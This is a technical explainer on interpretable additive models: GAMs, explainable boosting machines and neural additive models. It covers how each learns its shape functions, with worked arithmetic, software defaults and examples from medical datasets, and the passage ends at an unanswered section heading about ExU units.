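# Explainable boosting machines, neural additive models and GAMI-Net: how they work and what each gives up

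## What is an additive model, and what makes it readable?

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate curves, one for each input feature. Statisticians use GAMs mostly on tabular data, where each row is a case (such as a patient, loan or house) and each column is a feature (such as age, income or floor area). Each curve depends on a single feature, so it is easy to plot, and the plots together show everything that goes into a prediction.

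Hastie and Tibshirani introduced the class in *Generalized Additive Models* (1986). More recent models keep the form but learn the curves differently. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues presented in *InterpretML* (2019) along with a software package of that name, builds each curve from many small decision trees. The neural additive model (NAM), which Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues proposed in *Neural Additive Models* (2020), gives each feature its own small neural network. GAMI-Net also uses small networks, and adds a few terms that each depend on two features. All three give up the freedom to combine all the features in any way. An ordinary neural network keeps that freedom, which is why nobody can examine its parts one at a time.

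### From straight lines to curves

Linear regression, the oldest model of this kind, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant called the intercept. If age is a feature, each extra year changes the prediction by the same amount, whether the person goes from 20 to 21 or from 80 to 81.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a probability must lie between 0 and 1, but a plain sum can fall outside that range. Logistic regression therefore models the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". Log-odds can take any value. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.9 to about +2.2, and 0.1 to about −2.2.

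A GAM keeps the sum and replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β is the intercept, and each fᵢ is a shape function, the learned curve for feature xᵢ. A shape function's value for one case is that feature's contribution, and the whole right-hand side is the score. The link function g converts the expected outcome into the score. For a numerical outcome such as a house price, g usually leaves the expected outcome unchanged; for a yes-or-no outcome, g is the log-odds formula above. The model makes a prediction by applying the inverse of g to the score, which for log-odds gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Many papers describe this step as passing the sum "through the link function", though strictly it uses the inverse. Linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every fᵢ is a straight line.

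The gain over straight lines can be large. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, fitted a GAM to 1,030 measurements of concrete strength. Strength rose almost linearly with cement content but curved sharply with water content and age, so a single slope for either would have been misleading.

Hastie and Tibshirani modeled one feature at a time because of a shortage of data. The natural way to estimate an outcome without assuming a formula is to average similar cases, but with many features there are hardly any. Dividing ten features into ten bands each gives ten billion combinations, compared with a hundred bands if each feature is treated separately.

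### Centring, and one prediction worked by hand

The equation alone does not determine the curves uniquely. Adding 5 to every value of f₁ and subtracting 5 from every value of f₂ shifts both charts but leaves every prediction unchanged. Modellers therefore centre each curve by subtracting its average over the training data, so that it averages zero, and add that average to the intercept. A positive contribution then raises the score relative to the training average, and a negative one lowers it.

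Centring also lets an analyst delete a term without raising or lowering the predictions overall, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) point out in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. This is exact for the score but only approximate for probabilities, because the average of several probabilities differs from the probability at the average score.

Take an invented model that estimates a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, with an intercept of −2.0. For one patient the age curve returns +0.8, the temperature curve −0.3 and the curve for breathing rate +0.5. The score is

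−2.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = −1.0

and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.0), or about 0.27. With the intercept alone it would have been about 0.12, so this patient's three features together more than double the estimated risk.

Contributions add up on the log-odds scale, so a contribution of +0.8 always multiplies the odds by about 2.2, but its effect on the probability depends on the rest of the score. It raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.69 when the rest of the score is 0, but only from 0.007 to 0.015 when the rest is −5.

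Caruana and colleagues trained a real model of this risk on records of pneumonia patients. Its age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, climbs through zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. In a model without two-feature terms, that difference of 0.62 would give an 86-year-old nearly 1.9 times the odds of death of an otherwise identical 50-year-old. The curve also has a small jump at 67, which may not reflect a jump in the risk itself. Caruana and colleagues list retirement, with the change of health insurance it brings, as a possible explanation, along with overfitting and correlation with other features. They warn against reading any of the curves as cause and effect.

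### The charts are the model

Agarwal and colleagues call the graphs of a NAM an "exact description" of how it computes a prediction, and the same is true of any GAM. Someone with only the graphs and the intercept could work out every prediction by hand, reading the height of each graph and adding the heights to the intercept. Nori and colleagues describe each shape function in an EBM as a lookup table, so an EBM computes its predictions in nearly the same way.

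The better-known tools for explaining predictions start from a trained model that is too complex to read. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the complex model's behaviour around a single case and uses the simple model's coefficients as the explanation. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), gives each feature an importance value for one prediction, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

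SHAP values, like a GAM's contributions, sum to the prediction, but they depend on an extra choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that they are unique only once someone has fixed a "value function", a rule for what counts as the model's output when only some of the features are known. A GAM's contributions need no such rule because they are the numbers the model adds. SHAP values also apply to one patient at a time. Two 70-year-olds may get different SHAP values for age, because the underlying model may treat age differently depending on their other features. In a GAM, every 70-year-old gets the same contribution from age, so one chart covers them all.

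An explanation from outside a model can also be wrong about it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes such explainers as surrogates that work only from a model's inputs and outputs, leaving a gap that engineering cannot close. That fits LIME well but is too sweeping for the Shapley-value algorithms designed around one kind of model, several of which use its internal structure. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, discuss COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the approximation, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS beyond its links with age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that this conclusion did not follow. If COMPAS had been a published GAM,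 ProPublica could have examined it directly instead of approximating it.

Even when the charts describe a model exactly, it is easy to understand only if the features mean something to the reader and there are not too many charts. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, far too many to inspect, so they sorted the terms by their contribution to one patient's risk and showed the top six. People may misread the charts even when there are only a few.

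### Adding pairs of features

A GAM cannot represent a pairwise interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The interaction is the part of the prediction that depends on two features jointly and cannot be written as a sum of their main effects, the parts that depend on one feature alone. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the definition with the formula log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. For positive values, the first term equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), so x₁ and x₃ do not interact. The product x₂x₃ cannot be written as a sum of a function of x₂ and a function of x₃, so these two features interact.

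Their remedy was to add shape functions for selected pairs, which gives the model class they named GA²M:

g(E[y]) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum includes only the chosen pairs. In the pneumonia data, 46 features make 1,035 possible pairs, and Caruana and colleagues' model uses ten of them.

A pair's shape function is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution at each point. To read it for one patient, a reader finds the point where the patient's two values meet, looks up its colour on the scale, and adds that number to the score like any other contribution. The pneumonia model has such a map for age and cancer, which shows two patterns that a single age curve could not show together. Among patients with cancer, the risk is highest for the youngest and declines for those who get the disease later in life, while among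 patients without cancer it rises with age.

An additive model can even consist of two-feature surfaces alone. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) predicts survival on the Titanic from an intercept of −0.010 and three such surfaces. For one passenger, who died, the surfaces contribute +0.005, −2.012 and +0.097. Adding the intercept gives a score of about −1.92, which corresponds to a survival probability of about 0.13.

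Heat maps make a model somewhat harder to read. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, concede that surfaces are harder to visualise than curves, and Koike finds the surfaces that EBMs produce so irregular that a practitioner cannot check them against existing knowledge of the subject. Another difficulty is that the same GA²M can be drawn as different sets of curves and surfaces that give identical predictions.

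### Fitting the curves

For decades the standard shape function was a spline, a smooth curve built as a weighted sum of simple basis functions. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) names the two settings that control its flexibility, the number of basis functions and a smoothing constant, λ. The fit minimises the prediction error plus λ times a penalty for wiggliness, which is the integral of the curve's squared second derivative. A very large λ forces a straight line. Hastie and Tibshirani fitted several curves together by backfitting, which works with any smoother. The procedure starts with every curve at zero and fits the first to the outcome. It fits the second to the residual, which is the outcome minus the current model's prediction, and continues through the features. Then it returns to the first curve and replaces it with a new one fitted to whatever the other curves leave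 unexplained. The rounds continue until the error stops falling.

The wiggliness penalty also makes splines miss sudden jumps. Fitting the same rise into half the width multiplies the penalty by roughly eight, so the spline turns a jump into a slope. Lou and colleagues observe that many real relationships do have jumps. For example, water freezes at a particular temperature, and lenders and doctors apply cut-offs. On the concrete data, their splines had a root mean squared error (RMSE, lower is better) of 5.67, against 4.93 for shape functions made of small trees. On a music dataset, the splines did better, with an RMSE of 9.27 against 9.45 for the trees.

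A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as "age above 67", and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same final group, or leaf. If every split uses the same feature, the prediction stays flat between splits and jumps at each one, which suits effects that change abruptly at a threshold. However, a single small tree gives only a coarse approximation, and a single large tree fits the noise in the data.

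Boosting builds a detailed curve by fitting small trees in sequence. Each round fits a tree to the current residuals and adds its output to the model, scaled down by a factor called the learning rate. Backfitting replaces a feature's curve each time it refits it, whereas boosting only adds to the existing curve. If every tree uses only one feature, the trees for each feature sum to a curve in that feature, and the model is still a GAM. Ordinary gradient-boosted trees don't have this restriction. One tree may split on age and then on blood pressure, and the model is then no longer additive.

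Bagging reduces noise by training many copies of a model, each on a random resample of the rows, and averaging them, so that quirks of particular rows tend to cancel. The spread among the copies also gives a rough error bar for each point on a curve. Caruana and colleagues used 100 copies to compute theirs. In Lou and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate GAMs combined boosting with bagging, usually with trees of only two to four leaves.

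A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The common ReLU unit, for instance, replaces negative results with zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the error would change with each weight, and every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, repeatedly. A network with many inputs mixes them in its first layer and doesn't restrict how they interact, but a network with one input and one output computes a curve, which can serve as a shape function just as a spline or a staircase can.

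## How does an explainable boosting machine learn its curves?

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns its curves by boosting small single-feature trees, switching to another feature after each tree. After hundreds or thousands of passes through the features, it adds up the trees for each feature into one table of numbers, and the feature's curve is a plot of that table.

The method builds on the boosted, bagged trees that did best in a 2012 comparison by Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, and on the feature pairs that Lou and colleagues added a year later. Nori and colleagues released a fast implementation in C++ and Python in 2019. Its developers have kept changing the training procedure, and today's default differs from the published one in a way that affects how to read the charts.

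### Sorting values into bins

The software first divides each numerical feature into at most 1,024 bins, which are ranges of neighbouring values that the model treats as identical. The bins hold roughly equal numbers of cases, so they are narrow where data are plentiful and wide where data are scarce. With 100,000 patients, each bin of a finely measured feature holds about 100. Binning saves time because a tree only considers splits between bins, and the software can find the best split from the bins' totals without going back to individual patients. It also limits the detail of the finished curve, though InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* reports that using more than 1,024 bins changes accuracy very little.

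The outermost bins have no outer edge. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* uses the example of a feature with the values 7, 8 and 9, for which the software puts boundaries at 7.5 and 8.5. Any new value above 8.5 falls in the top bin, so the model treats 900 like 9. Every EBM curve is therefore flat beyond the range of the training data.

A categorical feature, such as country, has one table entry per category. If the categories have an order, such as low, medium and high, a tree can split only along that order. Otherwise the software sorts the categories by their residuals and splits the sorted list, as LightGBM, a widely used package for boosted trees, also does. It pools categories with fewer than ten cases. A category that never appeared in training goes into a reserved bin that contributes zero.

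Missing values have a reserved bin too. By default each tree gives that bin its own leaf, so cases with missing values get their own contribution instead of sharing one with cases that have low or high values. This can lead to overfitting, especially when few values are missing, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. A bigger problem for readers is that the charts leave this contribution out, so they don't fully describe an EBM trained on incomplete data. Users have to look it up in the model's table, or recode missing values as an extreme number such as −1000 that will appear on the chart, as InterpretML's *EBM Internals* explains for classification.

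### One round by hand

Suppose four cases have two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and outcomes y of 6, 8, 10 and 16. The intercept is the average outcome, 10, which leaves residuals of −4, −2, 0 and +6. The learning rate is 0.1.

The first tree splits on x₁. The two cases with x₁ = 0 have an average residual of −3, and the two with x₁ = 1 have an average of +3. The software adds a tenth of each average to f₁, which becomes −0.3 at 0 and +0.3 at 1. It then updates the residuals and fits the next tree on x₂. The average residual is −2 where x₂ = 0 and +2 where x₂ = 1, so f₂ becomes −0.2 at 0 and +0.2 at 1.

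| x₁ | x₂ | y | Residual at the start | After the tree on x₁ | After the tree on x₂ | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | −4 | −3.7 | −3.5 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | −2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | +6 | +5.7 | +5.5 | +1 |

By default, InterpretML requires at least four cases in every leaf, so it would not make these splits, but the arithmetic is the same on real data.

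In the second round, the average residuals have shrunk to ∓2.7 for x₁ and ∓1.8 for x₂, so the curves grow to ∓0.57 and ∓0.38. Each round closes a tenth of the gap between each curve and its limit, which is ∓3 for f₁ and ∓2 for f₂. After n rounds, f₁ is ∓3(1 − 0.9ⁿ) and f₂ is ∓2(1 − 0.9ⁿ), so both are within 1% of their limits after 44 rounds.

At those limits the model predicts 5, 9, 11 and 15, and the residuals are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The two cases with x₁ = 0 have residuals of +1 and −1, which average zero. The same holds for x₁ = 1 and for both values of x₂, so a one-feature tree has nothing left to fit. The remaining residuals form a pairwise interaction, +1 when the two features match and −1 when they differ. An EBM can capture it only with a two-feature surface, which it fits in a later stage.

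For yes-or-no outcomes, the residual is the outcome (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability p, but the curves are on the log-odds scale. InterpretML converts residuals to that scale with LogitBoost, which divides the total residual in a leaf by the sum of p(1 − p) over the leaf's cases. If every predicted probability in a leaf is 0.5 and the average residual is 0.1, the tree returns 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4, which the learning rate then scales down.

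### Sharing credit among related features

The order of the features makes no difference in the four-case example because x₁ and x₂ are unrelated, but it can matter a great deal when features overlap. Suppose a dataset contains the same feature twice, and its true effect is ∓3. With a learning rate of 1, the copy fitted first is assigned the whole effect in one step, and the other is assigned none. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first copy is assigned ∓0.3, the second ∓0.27, a tenth of what remains, and they alternate until they reach ∓1.58 and ∓1.42. At 0.04, InterpretML's current default for regression, they end at ∓1.53 and ∓1.47. Nori and colleagues rotate through the features with a very low learning rate so that the order hardly matters and the effect is shared between related features.

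When two features are similar but not identical, they share less credit as training goes on. Suppose x₂ matches x₁ in 90% of cases, each feature is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, and the outcome depends on x₁ alone. After 25 rounds of rotating between the features at a learning rate of 0.04, f₁ is ∓1.55 and f₂ is ∓0.96. After 250 rounds they are ∓2.81 and ∓0.19, close to the true answer of ∓3 and 0. How much credit x₂ keeps therefore depends partly on when training stops.

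At each step, ordinary gradient boosting chooses whichever split reduces the error most, instead of rotating through the features. In this example it would choose x₁ every time and leave the curve for x₂ flat. That is correct here, but the same method can hide a feature's modest effect when a related feature has a stronger one. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) built a best-first EBM and compared it with the rotating one on ten classification datasets. They measured how widely each model spreads its predictive power by adding its curves back one at a time, most useful first, and tracking how fast the error fell. A score near 0 means that a few features provide nearly all the predictive power, and a score near 50 means that all features contribute about equally. The rotating EBM averaged 20.4 and the best-first one 16.2, with almost the same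 accuracy. The difference in scores is modest, but the rotating EBM's was higher on every dataset.

### What the current version does instead

Since February 2024, the default has been what an InterpretML maintainer calls "semi-greedy" boosting, which is closer to picking the best feature at each step than to pure rotation. In InterpretML's *Some hyperparameter questions*, the maintainer explains that pure rotation tended to overfit some features and underfit others. Some of the jaggedness in EBM charts seemed to come from late steps on features whose curves would otherwise have been smoother.

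In each round the software sweeps through all the features and records each one's gain, which is how much a new tree on that feature would reduce the error. It then takes a series of greedy steps, each on the feature with the highest recorded gain. The recorded gains go slightly out of date as the model changes, but each step is so small that they stay roughly right until the next sweep. With 100 features and current settings, the software takes 1,000 greedy steps after every sweep.

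Before that, training has an opening phase, which also became standard in February 2024. It lasts 75 rounds for classification and 500 for regression, and its trees split at random points rather than the best ones. According to InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs*, random splits avoid early overfitting and set up a smooth outline, to which the later rounds add any sharp transitions. After the opening phase, the full sweeps only refresh the gains and no longer change the curves.

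An EBM trained with today's defaults may therefore not share credit as evenly as the round-robin EBM that Chang and colleagues studied. InterpretML's own overview, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, still describes the round-robin procedure. Setting the parameter `greedy_ratio` to 0 restores it.

### Stopping, averaging and the default settings

Boosting would eventually fit noise if it never stopped, so the software sets aside 15% of the cases, measures the error on them during training, and stops after 100 rounds without a meaningful improvement. Koch's *R/booster.R* (2023), the training loop in the package's R version, returns the model from the point where that error was lowest, so the rounds after that point don't affect the curves.

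The software also bags the whole procedure, training 14 copies (called outer bags), each with a different random split between training and held-out cases. Averaging the copies keeps the model additive, because the average of several sums equals the sum of the averages, so the 14 age curves become one. Each copy puts its steps in slightly different places, so the average is smoother than any single copy. Letting each copy overfit a little can even improve the result, since averaging removes much of the resulting noise.

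Training can also use inner bagging, which fits several trees to random subsets of the residuals at every step and averages them. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 25 inner and 25 outer bags on records of about 150,000 births, so each step on one feature took 625 trees across the 25 copies. In 2019 Nori and colleagues recommended 100 of each for the best accuracy and interpretability. Inner bagging is now off by default because 20 inner bags make training about 20 times slower.

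| Setting | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Bins per feature | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Bins per feature in a pair | 64 | 64 |
| Leaves per tree | 2 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Opening rounds with random splits | 75 | 500 |
| Maximum number of rounds | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Outer bags | 14 | 14 |
| Inner bags | none | none |
| Number of pairs | 3 × number of features | 5 × number of features |

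The default number of pairs has changed most. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, InterpretML included no pairs by default until January 2021, when it began to add ten. With its 46 features, the pneumonia model would get 138 pairs by today's default, whereas Caruana and colleagues used ten. The developers advise choosing the number by how many charts people can reasonably read. They suggest training with more pairs than necessary and then dropping the least important. The default may improve accuracy, but it produces far more heat maps than anyone is likely to check.

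### From thousands of trees to one table

A tree with a single split assigns one number to all the bins on its left side and another to all the bins on its right. The software adds these numbers to that feature's table and can then discard the tree, so a curve made from 20,000 trees takes up no more space than one made from 200.

*EBM Internals* shows a toy model trained on three cases: Peru with a value of 7 and an outcome of 450, Fiji with 8 and 550, and Peru with 9 and 350. The intercept is 450. The country table holds −42.3 for Peru and +84.6 for Fiji. The value table holds +42.3 below 7.5, +15.4 from 7.5 to 8.5, and −57.7 above 8.5. For the Fijian training case, the sum is 450 + 84.6 + 15.4 = 550, which matches the data exactly because the developers overfitted the model on purpose. For a new Fijian case with a value of 7.2, the model would predict 450 + 84.6 + 42.3, or about 577.

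Prediction therefore takes little computation. A classifier with 20 features and the default 60 pairs needs 80 lookups and 80 additions per case. Nori and colleagues describe EBMs as among the fastest models at prediction time but somewhat slower to train than similar methods, and the release notes in *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026) list a further speed-up, mainly for predicting one case at a time. Nearly all the storage goes to the pairs. In that classifier, the single-feature curves take up at most about 20,000 numbers and the pair surfaces at most about 246,000.

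### Jumps, real and false

Since every tree adds a step, an EBM curve can change abruptly from one bin to the next. Chang and colleagues found an example in MIMIC-II, a set of intensive-care records. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood, and the EBM's curve for it shows a sudden drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. Doctors often don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone preparing the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The drop comes from these low-risk patients. A spline fitted to the same data could not reproduce the sudden drop and was distorted between 300 and 600, so it underestimated the risk for patients in that range. If the gaps had stayed blank, an EBM would have given these patients the separate contribution for missing values.

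The curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers, which lowers their risk. Splines missed these dips too.

The same flexibility can produce false jumps. Chang and colleagues also generated artificial outcomes from a smooth spline model, so that they knew the true curve for blood pressure. The EBM still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A jump on an EBM chart is therefore a reason to look at the data, but it can't establish a threshold by itself.

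Their experiments predate the opening phase of random splits, and that phase should reduce false jumps. The developers' main demonstration of the phase uses 50,000 artificial cases with known curves, and the EBM recovers smooth, square and sawtooth waves. However, this EBM was trained with 5,000 opening rounds, ten times the default, and an extra smoothing penalty, so the demonstration shows what a well-tuned EBM can do and is weaker evidence about one trained with the defaults.

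### Keeping and editing curves

An EBM keeps a curve for every feature, including useless ones, which ordinary boosted trees can ignore. In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell used 85 features to predict which customers would buy caravan insurance. The resulting model had 162 terms, 85 of them curves and 77 surfaces. A model with 300 features would have at least 300 charts.

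Users can remove or change terms after training. Because the model is a set of tables, raising one entry by 0.2 raises the score of every case in that bin by 0.2 and affects no other case. InterpretML has functions for deleting a curve, multiplying it by a constant, and forcing it to rise or fall steadily. Greenwell also points to GAM Changer, an interactive tool for editing the curves.

It usually makes sense to edit a curve after training, because related features can make up for a change made earlier. For example, Bosschieter and colleagues point out that leaving race out of the training data doesn't necessarily remove bias, since correlated features can carry part of its effect. They suggest training with race and ethnicity included, so that those curves absorb the effect, and then flattening them before anyone uses the model.

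InterpretML's developers give similar advice for a curve that should only rise, such as one for a known risk factor. If the software enforces the rule during training, the model may shift the dip to a correlated feature, and the chart will no longer show the problem. Their function for enforcing the rule after training adjusts only the single-feature curve. If the feature also appears in a surface, its total effect can still fall in places, so a user who needs a guarantee has to leave that feature out of the pairs.

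## How does a neural additive model learn its curves?

A neural additive model (NAM) has one network per feature, and all the networks train at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues tried two kinds of feature network. One has three layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units, with 6,401 parameters per feature. The other has a single layer of 1,024 exp-centred units (ExUs), a type they invented, and about half as many parameters. Generalized additive neural networks already had one network per feature in 1999, but each usually had only one to five hidden units, and a person had to study plots to decide when to add another unit.

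### Training all the networks at once

A NAM trains the networks for all its features together, whereas an EBM takes turns between features. At each step, the NAM predicts the outcomes for a batch of 1,024 cases and measures the error, using squared error for numerical outcomes and cross-entropy for yes-or-no outcomes. (Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened.) Backpropagation then adjusts every network.

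Because the score is a sum, the error changes at the same rate whichever contribution changes. That rate is 2 × (prediction − outcome) for squared error, and p − y for cross-entropy, where y is the outcome, 0 or 1. Apart from the sign and the factor of 2, this is the residual, so all the networks respond to the same residuals at the same time. In the four-case example used earlier for the EBM, the network for x₁ would move towards ∓3 while the network for x₂ moved towards ∓2. Without any extra penalties, both would learn the same curves as the EBM.

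The two methods differ more in how correcting one part of a curve affects the rest. All the values on a network's curve depend on the same weights, so changing them to improve the curve at age 67 also moves it at 60 and 75.

Training runs for up to 1,000 passes through the data, and the learning rate falls by 0.5% after each pass. It ends early if the error on held-out cases stops improving. Agarwal and colleagues then centre each curve, as modellers do with any GAM.

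### Why ordinary networks smooth over jumps

A large enough network can approximate almost any curve, but training may not find the right weights. Agarwal and colleagues showed this with a toy dataset of 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. They gave each point a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and used it to draw 100 yes-or-no labels, making 10,000 rows. The correct curve therefore jumps at random from one point to the next. The test measures whether a network can memorise a jagged pattern, not how well it predicts new cases.

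Neighbouring points are only 0.02 apart but differ by about 1.3 on the log-odds scale on average. To fit them, the curve needs slopes of about 60 and often has to reverse direction at the next point. A network with one layer of 1,024 ReLU units, trained for 10,000 passes, learned a fairly smooth curve instead, as did the network with three layers.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a general tendency of neural networks to learn smooth functions first. The shape of a ReLU unit also makes narrow spikes hard to fit. The unit returns zero up to some point, then rises or falls in a straight line all the way to the edge of the chart. Drawing one narrow spike takes three units. The first turns the curve up with a slope of 60, the second changes the slope by −120 at the peak, and the third adds 60 to level it off. If the last slope is wrong by 1, the curve drifts away from the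 correct value, and for a spike near the left edge the error can reach almost 2 at the right edge.

The networks did fit the toy data when every training step used all 10,000 rows instead of a batch, according to a footnote in the paper. So the failure comes from the training method, not a lack of capacity, and changing the type of unit is only one way to fix it.

### The ExU unit

An ordinary unit computes f(wx + b), where f is a fixed function such as ReLU and training adjusts w and b. An ExU computes

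h(x) = f(e^w (x − b))

An ExU's slope is e^w instead of w, so a small change in w can change the slope a lot. At w = 4 the slope is about 55, and raising w by 0.1 increases it to about 60, whereas the same change would move an ordinary unit's slope by only 0.1. Adam, the version of gradient descent that Agarwal and colleagues used, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary unit would need about 5,900 steps to go from a slope of 1 to 60, while an ExU would need about 410.

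The slope of an ExU also doesn't affect where it switches on. With a ReLU, that point is x = b. An ordinary unit switches on at −b/w, so the point moves whenever training makes the unit steeper.

An ExU can't represent anything that an ordinary unit with a large weight couldn't. It only makes steep slopes easier to reach.

Agarwal and colleagues usually cap the ReLU at 1. Each unit then rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of e^(−w), which is about 0.018 at w = 4, and stays at 1 after that. With the cap, making this ramp steeper no longer changes the curve far away from it. The next layer multiplies the ramp by a weight, which may be negative, so a unit can produce a step up or a step down. A capped ExU is therefore close to a tree with a single split, and a feature network with 1,024 of them resembles a sum of 1,024 such trees.

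A drawback of the cap is that only cases that fall on a unit's ramp affect its w and b. If the cases are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a ramp 0.018 wide covers fewer than 1% of them. The network therefore needs many units, and their starting weights matter. With standard starting weights, ExU networks failed on jagged curves too. Agarwal and colleagues instead draw each w from a normal distribution with a mean between 3 and 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives typical slopes of 20 to 55. The curve therefore starts out jagged and random, and training has to correct it. With this start, the ExU network fitted the toy data much better than the ReLU network.

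### Keeping the curves from fitting noise

A network that can memorise random jumps will also memorise noise in real data, and even ReLU networks have enough parameters to do so. Radenovic and colleagues used a version of the FICO credit application dataset with 39 columns, so their NAM had about 250,000 parameters, but they trained it on only 7,321 rows. Agarwal and colleagues limit overfitting in four ways besides early stopping.

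Dropout switches off a random share of the units in each feature network at every training step. This prevents units from depending on one another to cancel errors, and the finished network, with all its units on, behaves like an average of many thinned networks. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the age curves from an intensive-care model trained with 20% dropout, and the thinned networks' curves were much more jagged than the full network's.

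Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks at random. When two features carry overlapping information, the model can't depend on just one of them, so it spreads the effect over both. An EBM gets a similar result by rotating through its features.

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights. In an ExU, it pulls w towards 0 and so the slope towards e⁰ = 1, which means a ramp stays steep only if the data support it.

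The output penalty is the average squared contribution across the features. It pushes a curve towards a flat line at zero unless the feature helps the prediction, but it doesn't remove the feature from the model.

The total loss is

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × output penalty + λ₂ × weight decay

Agarwal and colleagues used an automated search to choose λ₁, λ₂, the two dropout rates and the learning rate separately for each dataset. They also report which of the two feature networks they chose.

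| Dataset | Outcome | Feature network | Dropout | Feature dropout | λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | death in intensive care | ExU | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Credit Fraud | fraudulent card payment | ExU | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| COMPAS | reoffending | ReLU | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| FICO | credit score | ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| California Housing | house price | ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The ExU networks needed the most dropout, as expected for units that start out jagged. On the fraud data, the search selected a dropout rate of 0.8. Feature dropout helped on only one dataset, so most of these models have nothing designed to share credit between related features.

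### Reading the spread of an ensemble

Two NAMs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn somewhat different curves, and Radenovic and colleagues found that the curves often diverge, especially where there are few cases. Because of this variation, Agarwal and colleagues train an ensemble of 2 to 100 NAMs and average them, much as an EBM averages its bagged copies.

"Neural Additive Models: Interpretable Machine Learning with Neural Nets" plots the curve from each network in the ensemble as a thin, semi-transparent blue line. The lines merge into a dark band where they are similar and spread out where they differ. Pink bars behind them show how much data there is, with darker pink for more, so a reader can see whether a bump is based on thousands of patients or a handful.

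The lines can agree and still be wrong. If all the members use ReLU units and smooth over the same jump, the chart will show a narrow band in the wrong place. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) extends NAMs to delayed effects, such as that of a hot day on deaths over the following weeks, and tests their error bands on simulated data with known curves. Its 95% bands combine a statistical estimate of each member's uncertainty with the disagreement among members. They contained the true curve 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the simulation, so they understated the uncertainty somewhat. Without the disagreement among members, they contained it 81% to 90% of the time.

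### The same accuracy with different curves

Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with ExU units and NAMs with standard units on MIMIC-II, the intensive-care records in which missing lung measurements had been filled in with the average, 332. They scored the models by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both kinds of NAM scored about 0.829, and averaging an ensemble raised this to about 0.830.

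The curves from ExU units were clearly jumpier, most visibly for the lung measurement and for bilirubin, a substance the body makes when it breaks down red blood cells. The intensive-care NAM shows the same sudden drop in risk at 332 as the EBM. Its bilirubin curve rises steeply above 15 to 20 and falls above 50, where patients probably start to receive dialysis and other intensive treatment. The curve also dips near 35, and Agarwal and colleagues have no explanation for this.

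We can't tell from the AUC which set of curves is better. Like the spline, a smooth curve is wrong mainly for patients near 332, who are fewer than those at exactly 332, so the overall ranking of patients hardly changes. But the models may assign quite different contributions to a measurement of 320. Models with the same kind of unit also disagree in this way, because when features overlap, a model can assign part of one feature's effect to another.

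Jumpier curves are probably better for finding problems in the data, since the error at 332 doesn't show at all in a smooth one.

### Do ExU units help in practice?

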